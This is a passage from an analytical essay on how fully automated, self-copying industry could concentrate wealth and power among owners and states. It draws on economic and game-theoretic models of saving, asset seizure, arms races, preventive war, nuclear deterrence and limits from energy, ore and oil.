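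The winner also need not be the most patient. Under Ramsey's rule, an owner's wealth grows at (r − δ)/θ, where δ is the discount rate and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With r at 0.59, an owner with a discount rate of 2 per cent and a θ of 2 grows at 0.285 a year, while one with a discount rate of 10 per cent and a θ of 1 grows at 0.49. If they start with equal wealth, the second is almost eight times as rich as the first after ten years. Nakamura (2014), in *On Ramsey's conjecture with AK technology*, proved that even the most impatient household can end up with nearly all the capital if it is willing enough to shift its consumption to later years. Tsukahara (2016) extended the result to households that value wealth for its own sake. Among these, the most impatient household could own all the capital if capital is not very productive.

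### Patience against accuracy

Owners also differ in how well they judge investments. An old argument in finance holds that markets transfer wealth from people with wrong beliefs to people with right ones, until prices reflect the truth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found conditions under which this works. A companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), gives each trader a survival index. With p for the true probability of each outcome and q for the trader's estimate, it is

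survival index = −δ − Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum measures how wrong the trader's estimates are, and it is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses everything.

Suppose a risky industry does well in half of all years. One trader knows this and has a discount rate of 5 per cent, which gives an index of −0.05. Another thinks the industry does well in 60 per cent of years but has a discount rate of 2 per cent. The error lowers the second trader's index by 0.02, to −0.04. Because this is still the higher index, the mistaken trader eventually holds all the wealth, and prices permanently reflect the wrong belief. If the same trader had thought the industry does well in 70 per cent of years, the error would have lowered the index by 0.087, and the better-informed trader would have ended up with the wealth.

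A state that saves a lot can therefore afford some bad investments, but not an unlimited number of them.

This result requires that traders be able to insure against, or bet on, every possible event. Blume and Easley found that when they cannot, the market may fail to select the traders with accurate beliefs. A state could hardly insure against the confiscation of everything it owns abroad, so the condition fails for the risk that matters most. The result also requires that total resources stay bounded, or at least not grow too fast. Blume and Easley repeat this warning in *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), and it clearly applies to an economy that doubles every year. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies a growing economy, where survival depends on risk aversion as well as on patience and accurate beliefs. This agrees with Nakamura's result, because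 in standard models a single number, θ, stands for both risk aversion and reluctance to shift consumption over time.

### When saving stops correcting itself

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel ask what happens to private fortunes after full automation. Accumulation has so far been self-limiting because returns diminish. They illustrate this with a desert where a few people own all the oases. An owner who digs another well earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, and their combined income drops.

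Full automation would remove this check, because more capital would no longer lower returns or raise wages. In Trammell and Patel's first scenario, everyone has the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and nobody suffers losses. Inequality would then settle at a high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. (The coefficient is 0 when all incomes are equal and 1 when one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.) If some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, inequality keeps growing as the high savers pull further ahead.

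The rich may also earn higher returns. Some of the fastest-growing firms are private, and only their founders, early employees and large investors can own part of them. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today.

Trammell and Patel conclude that most capital would eventually belong to people who started rich, saved nearly everything, bound their heirs to do the same, and took the right amount of risk. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising the long-run growth of wealth, gives roughly the right amount. For example, a yearly project might either return two and a half times the stake or lose it all, with equal odds. An owner who stakes everything every year has the highest wealth on average, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left after ten years. Under the Kelly rule, the owner would stake a sixth of their wealth each year.

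Countries would diverge too. Poor countries now grow partly by putting cheap labour to work with imported machines, and full automation would remove that advantage. Their natural resources might not make up for the loss, since resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of South Africa's.

### Can people have enough?

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, doubts that the rich would go on accumulating for ever. In Patel's *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), he argued that people tire of what capital can make. Returns on capital then fall, which gives the rich less reason to invest, so they spend more, much of it on services valued partly for the human presence. People have become far richer since 1820, and labour still receives most of the income.

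Returns can fall in this sense even while robots copy themselves quickly. If one robot turns into 100 in a year, the interest rate measured in robots is about 10,000 per cent. But if each robot then trades for only a hundredth as many concert tickets, an owner who wants to hear concerts gains nothing by waiting.

Trammell set out the case for satiation in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) before arguing against it. Suppose a person's wellbeing is

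10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can add ten points and human services only one. Now fix L at 1 and let K grow, with prices that follow what one more unit of each is worth. Machine-made goods take 91 per cent of spending when K is 1, 48 per cent when K is 5, and about 1 per cent when K is 10. People end up spending almost everything on each other's services because they have had their fill of everything else.

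Trammell answers that a single exception could be enough. Someone who always wants more capital, perhaps to explore the universe, will save more than people who are satisfied with what they have. In the long run that person will own most of the wealth, and the economy will produce what that person wants. Two rivals each trying to own more than the other would have the same effect.

Imas replied that people rarely want accumulation for its own sake. Most want to be admired, he said, and the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. But he granted that the argument works for anyone who does want accumulation for its own sake, and he had no reply to the point that a few such people might be enough.

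Trammell has the stronger argument about who ends up owning the factories. People who have had enough of what machines make stop building more machines, so ownership would concentrate faster if most people were satiated. Imas's point is more relevant to wages and to what ordinary people buy.

Trammell also thinks satiation may be a long way off. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers, but inventors later came up with cars and telephones for people to buy.

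The owner who never has enough is likelier to be a state that wants to outgrow its neighbour than a private person.

### Why old fortunes did not take over

If one determined saver is enough, it is odd that no family already owns the world. Diminishing returns partly explain this, but determined savers could still have outgrown everyone else, as in Becker's proof. Trammell attributes their failure to "dissipation shocks", events that break up a fortune, such as when heirs spent the money or the founder left it to a foundation that gave it away.

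Patel adds that it used to be very hard to own a share of the whole economy. A small part of the economy of a hundred years ago accounts for most of the value created since, and a family that didn't invest in that part fell behind even if it never spent its capital. Index funds, which hold shares in every large company, solved much of this problem. The rise of private firms may bring the problem back, although Trammell expects broad ownership to keep getting easier in the long run.

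These explanations are plausible, but neither Trammell nor Patel tests them against the records of actual fortunes.

Heirs and foundations would probably be a weaker check in a fast-growing economy. Suppose a careful family saves 80 per cent of its income and everyone else saves 50, until a careless heir appears after thirty years. If capital returns 5 per cent a year, the family's wealth relative to everyone else's rises by a factor of about 1.6 over that time. At an r of 0.8, the factor is more than 1,300. Foundations in the United States must generally spend 5 per cent of their assets each year, which stops them from growing if they also earn 5 per cent. With returns of 59 per cent, they could spend the required amount and still reinvest nine-tenths of their income.

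Owners may also get better at preventing dissipation. Family trusts already let people leave wealth to descendants without letting them spend it quickly. Trammell and Patel expect more such arrangements, partly because an AI may be easier to bind to a policy than an heir. Owners who lived forever would not need to leave their wealth to heirs.

A new government with different priorities can squander a state's savings, as a careless heir can squander a fortune. In slow-growing economies, a thrifty government gains little before its successor takes over. But at an r of 0.8, a decade of saving 80 per cent gives a state an elevenfold lead over a rival that saves 50 per cent, and a later government would have to be extravagant for a long time to lose it.

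### When the owner is a state

All these results assume that owners keep what they own. In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that their argument depends on the unstated assumptions that governments will respect property claims of unlimited size and that people rather than AIs will remain the main owners of capital. He thinks neither condition is likely to last.

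The first assumption is especially doubtful between states. A household can take a property dispute to court, but a state that owns factories in another country depends on that country's government, which can tax the factories, freeze their profits or seize them. In 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, which Russia still owned on paper but could not use.

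In the example with half of the new factories abroad, suppose the half saver's government seizes all foreign property after ten years. The full saver's share of the two countries' capital falls from 98 per cent to 49 per cent. The half saver gains capital worth 27 times what its own people had built, which would have taken them more than eight years to accumulate. The temptation to seize grows with the full saver's success. After only two years, the same seizure would not quite have doubled the half saver's holdings.

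Today a government that seizes foreign factories deters future investors and loses the jobs they would have brought. An automated factory provides its host country with taxes and land rent but no wages, so the host has less to lose by seizing it. When two countries own property in each other's territory, the threat of retaliation can still deter seizures. But a country that saves much more than its rival will usually own more abroad than foreigners own within its borders, so it has more to lose if both sides seize each other's property.

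Ordinary taxes are less dangerous, because owners can respond by building elsewhere. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new money into the other country and earns 5 per cent, it takes around a decade for the holdings there to become twice as large as those in the first. At an r of 0.8 it takes six months. A host can therefore charge owners little more than its location is worth to them. Suppose plants take a year to come into use at home but only six months abroad, so capital grows at 0.49 a year at home and 0.59 abroad. The host could tax profits at about 22 per cent before owners would do equally well at home.

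Fast growth also gives owners some protection against seizure if they see it coming. If half of a state's factories are abroad and it builds new ones only at home for a year at r = 0.8, the share exposed to seizure falls to 22 per cent.

An owner can also try to enforce its claims. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30 per cent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The law worked because the American economy is far larger than Switzerland's. In the example, the host's industry is as large as the owner's, because the owner built half of its industry there. Trammell and Patel have the same worry about tax havens. In a world where capital alone drives growth, the country that attracts the most capital could outgrow all the others combined and ignore their sanctions.

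Building abroad therefore suits a state that wants income more than one that wants power, unless it could take its factories back by force. With growth of 0.49 at home and 0.59 abroad, a state that saves everything but refuses to invest abroad has 2.7 times less after ten years than if it had, though it controls all of it. A government that expects a confrontation might accept that loss.

A state with little industry of its own has fewer choices. Trammell suggests that poor countries should buy shares in the companies that automate the world economy. A country that owned 1 per cent of the world's capital could keep its 1 per cent by saving at the average rate, as long as the countries where the factories stand kept paying it dividends.

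## Turning factories into military power

A state that owns most of the world's factories can still lose them to a state with more weapons. *Wealth and Power*, a chapter on measuring the strength of states, distinguishes latent power (the social and economic ingredients of an army) from military power (such as armoured divisions and nuclear weapons). A state has to convert latent power into military power, which diverts output from growth.

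If a state reinvests a share s of its net output and puts a share a into arms, it consumes the remaining 1 − s − a. Its capital, K, still grows at s × r, and its stock of arms rises by a × r × K each year. The turnpike theorem implies that a state that wants the largest possible army in ten years should put off arming for most of that time, but this works only if nobody attacks in the meantime.

### What it takes to deter an attack

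*Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell 1993) models two states that must continually decide how to divide their resources between arms and the things they actually want, and whether to attack each other. Unlike the states in the saving race, these states don't care about rank. They arm because an unarmed state invites attack. Powell found conditions under which neither state attacks, and showed that one of the peaceful outcomes is better for both states than all the others.

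A much simpler game with invented numbers shows how a state might work out what it has to spend. Two states each have an income of 1 a year and spend a share a of it on arms. Either can surprise the other by putting a whole year's income into arms and attacking. Defence is easier than attack, so the attacker wins with probability 1/(1 + 3a). The winner never needs arms again and has an income of W a year, which is less than 2 because the war destroys something. The loser gets nothing. Let b be what a payoff next year is worth relative to the same payoff this year, so that a patient state has a b close to one. Peace is at least as good as attacking if

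1 − a ≥ bW / (1 + 3a)

| Patience, b | Winner's income, W | Arms needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.3 | 10% of income |
| 0.98 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 0.90 | 1.4 | 18% |
| 0.90 | 1.5 | no amount is enough |

Deterring a patient state takes more military spending because the losses from an attack come before the gains, and a patient state gives more weight to later gains. The patience that leads a state to build factories can therefore also make it a more dangerous neighbour. Deterrence also takes more spending as conquest becomes more rewarding, until deterrence fails altogether. In the last row, more arms would still lower the attacker's chance of winning, but they would leave less to consume in peacetime and so make peace less worth keeping.

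*The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager, 2024) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model. As attack becomes easier relative to defence, states that remain at peace have to spend more on arms and are worse off. In the model, peace is the only outcome if defence has an extreme advantage, and war is the only outcome if attack does.

Arms do not accumulate in Powell's model, so the choice is more like deciding how many soldiers to employ each year than how many missiles to own. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) lets them accumulate. In each period, two states can each build one unit of arms and then attack. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as the defender. The states stop building once neither could win by secretly adding one more unit, which Fearon calls a "break-out". Each state then has the smallest whole number of units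 above 1/(m − 1). If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, one unit each is enough. At 1.5 to one they need three units each, and at 1.1 to one they need eleven. If any advantage at all is enough to win, they keep building forever.

Fearon also found that two states may fight at the very start because they expect the race to a stable level to cost more than a war now. If one state can build faster, both may build steadily at first, and the risk of war appears later. If the faster state's advantage is large enough, it attacks at once.

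A state with a large civilian industry can build more weapons in a break-out. If its factories could produce more weapons in four months than its neighbour owns, it is dangerous even if it has no weapons today, and the neighbour will want a larger stock of its own as insurance. In Fearon's model, poor monitoring also raises the level of arms at which the race stops.

### From forces to victories

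Fearon's threshold makes the result of a war certain. Most economic models of conflict use a contest success function instead, a formula that turns two sides' military efforts into each side's chance of winning or share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two kinds. In the ratio form, a side with forces F₁ facing forces F₂ wins with probability

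p₁ = F₁^d / (F₁^d + F₂^d)

where d measures how decisive an advantage is. In the difference form, the chance depends on how many more units one side has:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

and k plays the part of d. The table gives the larger side's chance of winning.

| Forces | Ratio, d = 1 | Ratio, d = 3 | Difference, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 0 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 200 against 100 | 67% | 89% | 88% |
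| 2,000 against 1,000 | 67% | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 2,000 against 1,900 | 51% | 54% | 88% |

If two economies both grow tenfold, the ratio form leaves each side's odds of winning a war unchanged, while the difference form turns a modest lead into near-certain victory. For industries that double every year or so, the difference form would make the outcome depend mainly on who happened to be slightly ahead. The ratio form is probably the better guide to a contest that runs through many doublings, because a hundred extra tanks seem unlikely to matter as much among thousands as among dozens.

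The difference form better explains how a state with no arms can survive. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form suits wars in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted. A conqueror also has to find and carry off the spoils, which takes resources even if nobody resists.

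The choice between the ratio and difference forms determines whether disarmed peace is possible. Suppose neither side has any forces and they share a prize equally. Under the ratio form, a single rifle raises its owner's share from half to everything, so at least one side will always arm. Under the difference form, the first unit of arms raises its owner's share by only k/4. If k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100, that unit gains exactly what it costs, and both sides can stay disarmed. The difference form also allows one side to surrender. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more spends 66 on arms, and the other spends nothing but still keeps 7 per cent of the prize.

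Fast growth undermines even this gentler kind of peace. If a rival can seize an unarmed state's industry, and that industry grows from 100 to 500 in two years, the rival's first unit of arms becomes worth five times its cost.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

A richer state can afford more arms, but it also gives up more by making them, because its factories could be producing something else. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders therefore have reason to invest relatively more in conflict, and often improve their position by doing so. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

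Suppose one side has resources of 80 and the other has 20. Each divides its resources between arms and production, and the two then split their combined production according to the ratio form. The next table shows the outcome when each side makes its best choice of arms given the other's choice.

| Decisiveness, d | Richer side's arms | Poorer side's arms | Ratio of final incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
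| 1 | 25 | 20 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 3 | 31 | 20 | 3.7 to 1 |
| 4 | 31 | 20 | 5.5 to 1 |

The poorer side puts everything into arms in every row, while the richer side never spends as much as two-fifths. With d at 3 or below, the poorer side ends up nearer to its rival than the four-to-one ratio at which they started. With d at 4, the richer side's modest advantage in arms wins it so much of the total that the gap widens. (At a d of 1, a poorer side with at least a quarter of the combined resources would catch up entirely, because both sides would then choose the same amount of arms.)

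A large lead in output from reinvestment can therefore bring a much smaller lead in what a state can keep. In the earlier tables, the full saver had 55 times the half saver's output after ten years. If the two then played this game with a d of 1, the full saver's income would be about 6.5 times the half saver's. With a d of 4, it would be about 71 times.

But the game lasts only one round. A poor state that spends everything on arms every year does not grow, so its rival can afford more arms the next year. The paradox most helps a state that can win something lasting before the gap gets too wide.

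### Building first and arming later

Two states each start with capital of 1, no arms and an r of 0.8, and neither consumes anything. The builder reinvests all its net output for two years. The armer puts half its net output into arms and reinvests the other half. After t years of this, the builder has capital of e^(0.8t). The armer has capital of e^(0.4t) and arms of e^(0.4t) − 1, because it adds equal amounts of each.

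At the end of year two, the armer has arms worth 1.2 and the builder has none, but the builder has capital of 5.0 to the armer's 2.2. The builder now switches entirely to arms and makes 4.0 a year. If the armer carries on as before, the builder catches up in arms after 4.9 months. If the armer also switches entirely to arms, catching up takes 6.7 months.

The armer has more weapons than the builder for the first 29 months, not just the last five of them. For the first 24 months, the builder cannot resist any attack. Under the ratio form of the contest success function, the armer could win during that time with a very small force.

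The next table shows how the time needed to draw level depends on r. The last column assumes that the builder's factories stand idle for half a year while robots retool them to make weapons.

| r | Builder's capital at year 2 | Armer's capital | Armer's arms | Months to draw level | With half a year of retooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.08 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 21 |
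| 0.8 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 5 | 14 |
| 1.6 | 24.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 8 |

Faster copying helps the builder a great deal if its factories can switch to military production immediately. If they can't, most of the delay comes from retooling, so designing factories that can make either tractors or tanks may help the builder more than a higher r.

Some factories can't switch to making arms at all. Machinery and metals, which are useful for weapons, would make up nearly a quarter of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, but construction would make up another fifth. If the builder can put only half of its output into arms and reinvests the rest, it catches up in 11 months instead of five, though its economy keeps growing in the meantime.

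Obsolescence favours the builder. If arms lose 30 per cent of their value a year because better designs keep appearing, the armer's stock at year two is worth slightly under 1.0, and the builder draws level in less than four months. In a period of rapid invention, a state that arms early may accumulate weapons that are of little use by the time war comes.

The outcome depends most on what the armer can do with its weapons. If a strike at year two destroys half of the builder's factories and uses up very few of the armer's weapons, the builder needs 22 months of making only weapons to catch up. If the strike destroys more than 55 per cent, the builder has no weapons and less capital than the armer. Factories are large and fixed in place, and their locations are usually known. Burying or scattering them would help protect them, but it would also make them more expensive and slower to build,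 which lowers r.

The builder doesn't have to leave itself defenceless, however. If an attacker needs m times as many arms as the defender, the builder can keep 1/m of the armer's stock and reinvest the rest of its output. Its capital after t years is then

K = (1 − 1/m) × e^(0.8t) + (1/m) × e^(0.4t)

With m at 3, the builder has capital of 4.0 after two years, compared with 5.0 if it had built no arms. It is still nearly twice the size of the armer, and its growth rate rises back towards 0.8 because guarding against a slower-growing rival takes a shrinking share of its output. With m at 1.5, the builder has capital of 3.1. With m at 1, it must build as many weapons as the armer and gains nothing from wanting to save more. Even if the armer put its entire output into weapons and its own capital stayed at 1, a builder with a three-to-one defensive advantage would have capital of 3.6 after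 two years.

A state that intends to outgrow its rivals should usually build some defences first. Whether it can do so and still outgrow them depends on how much easier it is to defend than to attack. Nobody knows whether cheap autonomous weapons would favour defence or attack. Drones can stop an armoured column, but they can also strike factories far behind the front.

### When a rival should strike first

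If the armer sees that its advantage will disappear within months, it may decide to attack. But wars are destructive, so both sides could do better by agreeing to divide things roughly as a war would have divided them. The builder could offer territory, money or half its factories. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, explains that such a deal can fail even if each side knows exactly how strong the other is, because the builder can't commit itself to keep honoring the deal once it is stronger.

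The two sides are a rising state and a declining state, which share a fixed flow of benefits worth 1 a year. If they fight today, the rising state wins everything with probability p. Next year that probability will be p + Δ. War permanently reduces the declining state's yearly payoff by c_D and the rising state's by c_R. As before, b is the value of next year's payoff relative to this year's.

By fighting now, the declining state can expect 1 − p − c_D a year. If it waits, the most it can get this year is everything, which is 1. From next year on, the rising state could secure p + Δ − c_R by fighting, so it won't accept less than that, and the declining state can get at most 1 − (p + Δ − c_R) a year. The declining state is therefore sure to attack if

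1 − p − c_D > (1 − b) × 1 + b × (1 − p − Δ + c_R)

which simplifies to

bΔ > (1 − b)p + c_D + b × c_R

When b is close to one, this means that power shifts by more in a year than the two sides together would lose by fighting. The rising state can't compensate its rival because the most it can hand over in one year is that year's benefits. It would have to promise the rest, and next year it will be strong enough to break that promise.

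The unarmed builder easily meets this condition. At year two it would certainly lose a war, so p is zero. A year after switching to arms, it would have 4.0 to the armer's 2.3, which gives it a 63 per cent chance of winning under the ratio form with a d of 1. Suppose each side would lose 10 per cent of the benefits by fighting, and b is 0.9. The armer can then expect 0.9 a year if it attacks at once, but an average of at most 0.52 if it waits. It would attack unless each side would lose about 30 per cent or more of the benefits by fighting.

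More frequent bargaining would help, because the two sides could adjust the terms before the balance of power shifted far. But in the first month alone, the builder's chance of winning would rise from zero to 20 per cent, which is about enough to cause a war if each side would lose 10 per cent by fighting.

A guard force reduces the danger but does not remove it. If the builder has kept a third as many arms as the armer, its chance of winning is 25 per cent at the start and 61 per cent a year after it switches to making arms. The armer then attacks only if war costs each side less than about 16 per cent.

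Growth by itself is much less provocative. If two states start with equal output, grow at 0.8 and 0.4 a year, and keep their forces in proportion to output, the faster state's chance of winning a war rises from 50 to 60 per cent over the first year. The slower state would attack only if war cost each side less than about 2 per cent. If war cost more, the two could settle each year's shift in power with a small concession. The most dangerous moment in a plan to build first and arm later is therefore when rivals realise that the switch to arms is coming. A state that wants to outgrow its neighbours peacefully would do better to arm gradually, although it would then grow more slowly.

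Powell's condition suggests that outgrowing the world is much harder than it appears in Davidson's analysis, which leaves out military intervention. The leader may also have to deter several rivals at once. Forethought notes that the United States and its allies produce more than half of world output, so a state outside that group would face a coalition that produces more than it does. A builder facing ten states like the armer would need nearly six years just to match their combined capital, and during that time any of them could propose a joint attack.

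Secrecy may not protect the builder. Rivals won't attack to stop growth they can't see, but if they know they can't see it, they may assume the worst and arm anyway. Foreign ownership might work better. A rival whose citizens own a third of the builder's factories gains from the factories' growth and has less reason to bomb them, though this protects the builder only if the rival trusts it to keep paying dividends.

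### What nuclear weapons change

A nuclear-armed state that loses a conventional war can still destroy its enemy's cities, which raises the costs of war in Powell's condition. A probability can't rise by more than one, so with b at 0.9 the left-hand side cannot exceed 0.9. If war would cost each side at least half of what is at stake, no shift in power is fast enough to make a preventive attack worthwhile.

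A builder with a secure nuclear force could thus get through its vulnerable years, perhaps without giving up much growth. If such a force costs 5 per cent of its starting capital, an economy with an r of 0.8 can produce it in 23 days, and remains about 23 days behind where it would otherwise have been. But the armer can buy the same protection, and a builder that later becomes 55 times as large still can't conquer a rival that would respond to an invasion by destroying the builder's capital city.

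Output has less military value under nuclear deterrence because the number of missiles a state needs depends on the damage it has to threaten rather than on its enemy's production. In the example, the armer's weapons were worth 1.2 times its starting capital. If that capital matched the roughly $50 trillion of American buildings and equipment, the weapons would be worth about $60 trillion, more than fifty times current annual US military spending. A state could build an enormous nuclear arsenal for a small part of that, and beyond some point more output would only add to the destruction it could cause.

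A large enough lead might still defeat a nuclear deterrent. Suppose the weaker state has 200 missiles. If a surprise attack destroys 90 per cent of them and defences stop 90 per cent of the rest, two get through, which is probably enough to deter almost any government. If both figures rise to 99 per cent, the chance that even one gets through is about 2 per cent. The weaker state would then need 20,000 missiles to expect two to get through.

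Whether a state can defend itself against a rival's missiles depends on how much it costs to stop a missile compared with building one. If stopping one costs ten times as much, a state with twice its rival's output can't keep up, but a state with 55 times the output can. Missile defence is one of the few ways a very large economic lead could let a state defeat every rival. A rival that saw such defences being built would have a strong reason to act before they were finished, so Powell's problem would return. It could also look for ways around them, such as delivering a warhead by ship or smuggling it in.

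Nuclear threats also protect some things better than others. A government can credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for an invasion of its capital, but it would have trouble convincing anyone that it would risk its cities over empty desert or unclaimed seabed. A state with far more industry could take such places one at a time without ever giving its rival a good enough reason to use nuclear weapons. A large lead in output may therefore be more useful for gaining control of resources than for conquering countries.

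### Firepower without soldiers

Binder expects a country with fully automated industry to make more weapons of every type than its rivals can. Robots would staff the arms factories, and the army would need fewer and fewer soldiers. During the Second World War and the early Cold War, planners funded input-output tables largely to learn how quickly industry could produce arms. Binder's growth estimates are based on modern versions of these tables.

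Assuming full automation, the claim about production is well supported. An economy that can make more machine tools, robots and metals than its rivals can make more of most weapons, after some delay for retooling. Binder's claim that a two-year head start means four times the production is right for an economy that doubles every year. But by Binder's figures, an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months, so a two-year head start would make it only 2.3 times as large.

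It is less certain that four times the production would win a war. A state that turned all of that production into four times the forces would, under the ratio form, have an 80 per cent chance of victory with a d of 1, and 98 per cent with a d of 3. Neither figure accounts for nuclear weapons, the time the leader spent unarmed, or a rival that puts a larger share of its output into arms.

The claim about soldiers fits an existing trend. The share of people serving in the armed forces rose for centuries, peaked in the early twentieth century and has fallen since. No war has yet shown whether machines can hold a city after taking it. A conqueror might need some human soldiers to govern millions of hostile people, but it would need far fewer if it wanted only their mines and land.

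Replacing soldiers with robots also reduces what states lose by fighting, which makes Powell's condition easier to meet. Governments sometimes hesitate to start wars because their own citizens would die in them. If two states expected to lose mainly robots that they could replace within a year, a shift in power too small to cause a war today might cause one.

Full automation would also leave states with little reason to fight over factories. Capturing an undamaged industry as large as its own doubles a state's capital, but at an r of 0.8 a state that reinvests everything can do that by itself in ten and a half months. A war that lasted a year, or wrecked most of the factories, would be a slower way to grow than reinvesting. States might still fight over things that factories can't make, such as land, or because they feared what a neighbour's factories would produce next.

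## What happens when land, materials or energy run short

A shortage of land, ore or energy can slow a self-copying industry by making each new factory harder to supply. It can also cap the industry's final size. Slower growth only prolongs the competition between a state that saves more and one that saves less. A cap on size can erase the thriftier state's lead or make it permanent, depending on who owns the scarce resource.

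### The energy it takes to make energy

Every power source takes energy to build. Its energy payback time is how long it has to run before it has produced that much energy. If the payback time is T years, a power system that spends its whole output on copying itself can add at most 1/T of its capacity each year, so

growth rate ≤ 1/T

An economy that runs on this power cannot keep growing faster than that, even if everything else is free.

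Binder calculated payback times from the American tables for 2017, assuming that robots do the work, plants are in emergency use and nobody needs offices. Power generation now pays back in about a month. If ordinary solar panels supplied all the electricity, and electricity replaced fuel everywhere, payback would take 1.6 years. The von Neumann growth rate, r, would then fall from 1.15 to 0.48 a year, without allowing for construction lags.

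Ordinary solar panels take a long time to return the energy used to make them because their makers build them to last about 25 years. Such a long life is of little use to an economy that doubles every few months, so Binder designed a solar power system to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and rolls out over the ground like the sheeting farmers put on fields. A square metre delivers about 40 watts, averaged over day and night. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, each watt of capacity takes 0.9 megajoules to build and yields 0.086 megajoules a day, so the system returns the energy used to build it in a little over ten days.

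That would allow a doubling every week, but it leaves out the factories that make the parts. An aluminium smelting cell, for instance, has to run for 16 days before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy that went into building it. In an industry growing at a rate g per day, the average machine is only 1/g days old, so each machine has had little time to earn back its cost. Adding up 36 such processes gives a payback time, in days, of

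T = 10.4 + 154g

Setting g = 1/T gives 154g² + 10.4g = 1, or g = 0.054 a day, a doubling every 13 days. The next table also allows for the time needed to build the plants and process the materials.

| Design | Payback without factories | Fastest doubling, with factories and lags |
|---|---|---|
| Next to its users, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Next to its users, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
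| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Some of this is speculative. Nobody yet makes the required perovskite cells on a large scale, and the battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The estimates of how light the plants could be also come from Claude. But even if the factories were as heavy as today's, the system could still double in about a month, so the conclusion that energy need not limit growth to one doubling a year would hold despite fairly large errors.

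The rest of the economy probably could not keep up. Binder finds that even free energy would raise r only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. Even so, the choice of panel would matter more than a large difference in saving. A state with almost free energy that saved half its output would grow at about 0.75 a year, while one that saved everything but relied on ordinary panels would grow at 0.48.

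### Poorer ore and less oil

Miners usually dig the best ore first. If the next deposit contains half as much metal per ton, they have to crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal, so the cost of mining rises roughly as one over the ore grade. Smelting costs stay about the same, because miners concentrate the ore to a standard grade before smelting.

Among bulk metals, this matters most for copper. The average ore grade has fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's capital means mining about as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how this would change the amount of equipment needed for each ton.

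| Size of the world economy | Grade of the next ore | Mining equipment per ton of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5% | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 |

The relationship probably stops holding at a copper grade of around 0.1 per cent. Above that grade, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. Below it, the copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

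Industry can avoid most of this cost by switching to aluminium, which makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable has to be thicker than a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Aluminium motors are about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. In any case, mining is a small part of what a growing industry needs. In Binder's model, making the mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc 20 times as expensive only lowers r from 0.79 to 0.75.

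Those are world averages, and a single state could be worse off. Most of the world's dysprosium, which magnets need in order to work at high temperatures, comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. A rival could refuse to sell it, and the substitutes make much weaker magnets.

The estimates also stop at ten times today's economy, a size the full saver in the earlier examples reaches in about three years. Known resources of iron ore exceed 800 billion tons, but at 100 times today's rate of mining they would last about three years. After that, miners would have to use poorer rock. Ordinary rock is about 5 per cent iron, compared with 30 per cent for the poorest ores now in use, so they would need to dig six times as much rock for the same amount of iron. The extra work would be a heavy burden but would not stop growth.

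Oil is a more serious problem, because people burn it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and can recover about 1,500 billion more. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels used so far went into building the capital that exists today. At that rate, quadrupling the capital would take another 1,500 billion barrels, essentially all the oil that is left. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

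A switch to electricity avoids the shortage but slows growth. With plants in emergency use and no construction lags, Binder's model gives these rates:

| Energy supply | r |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's costs | 0.79 |
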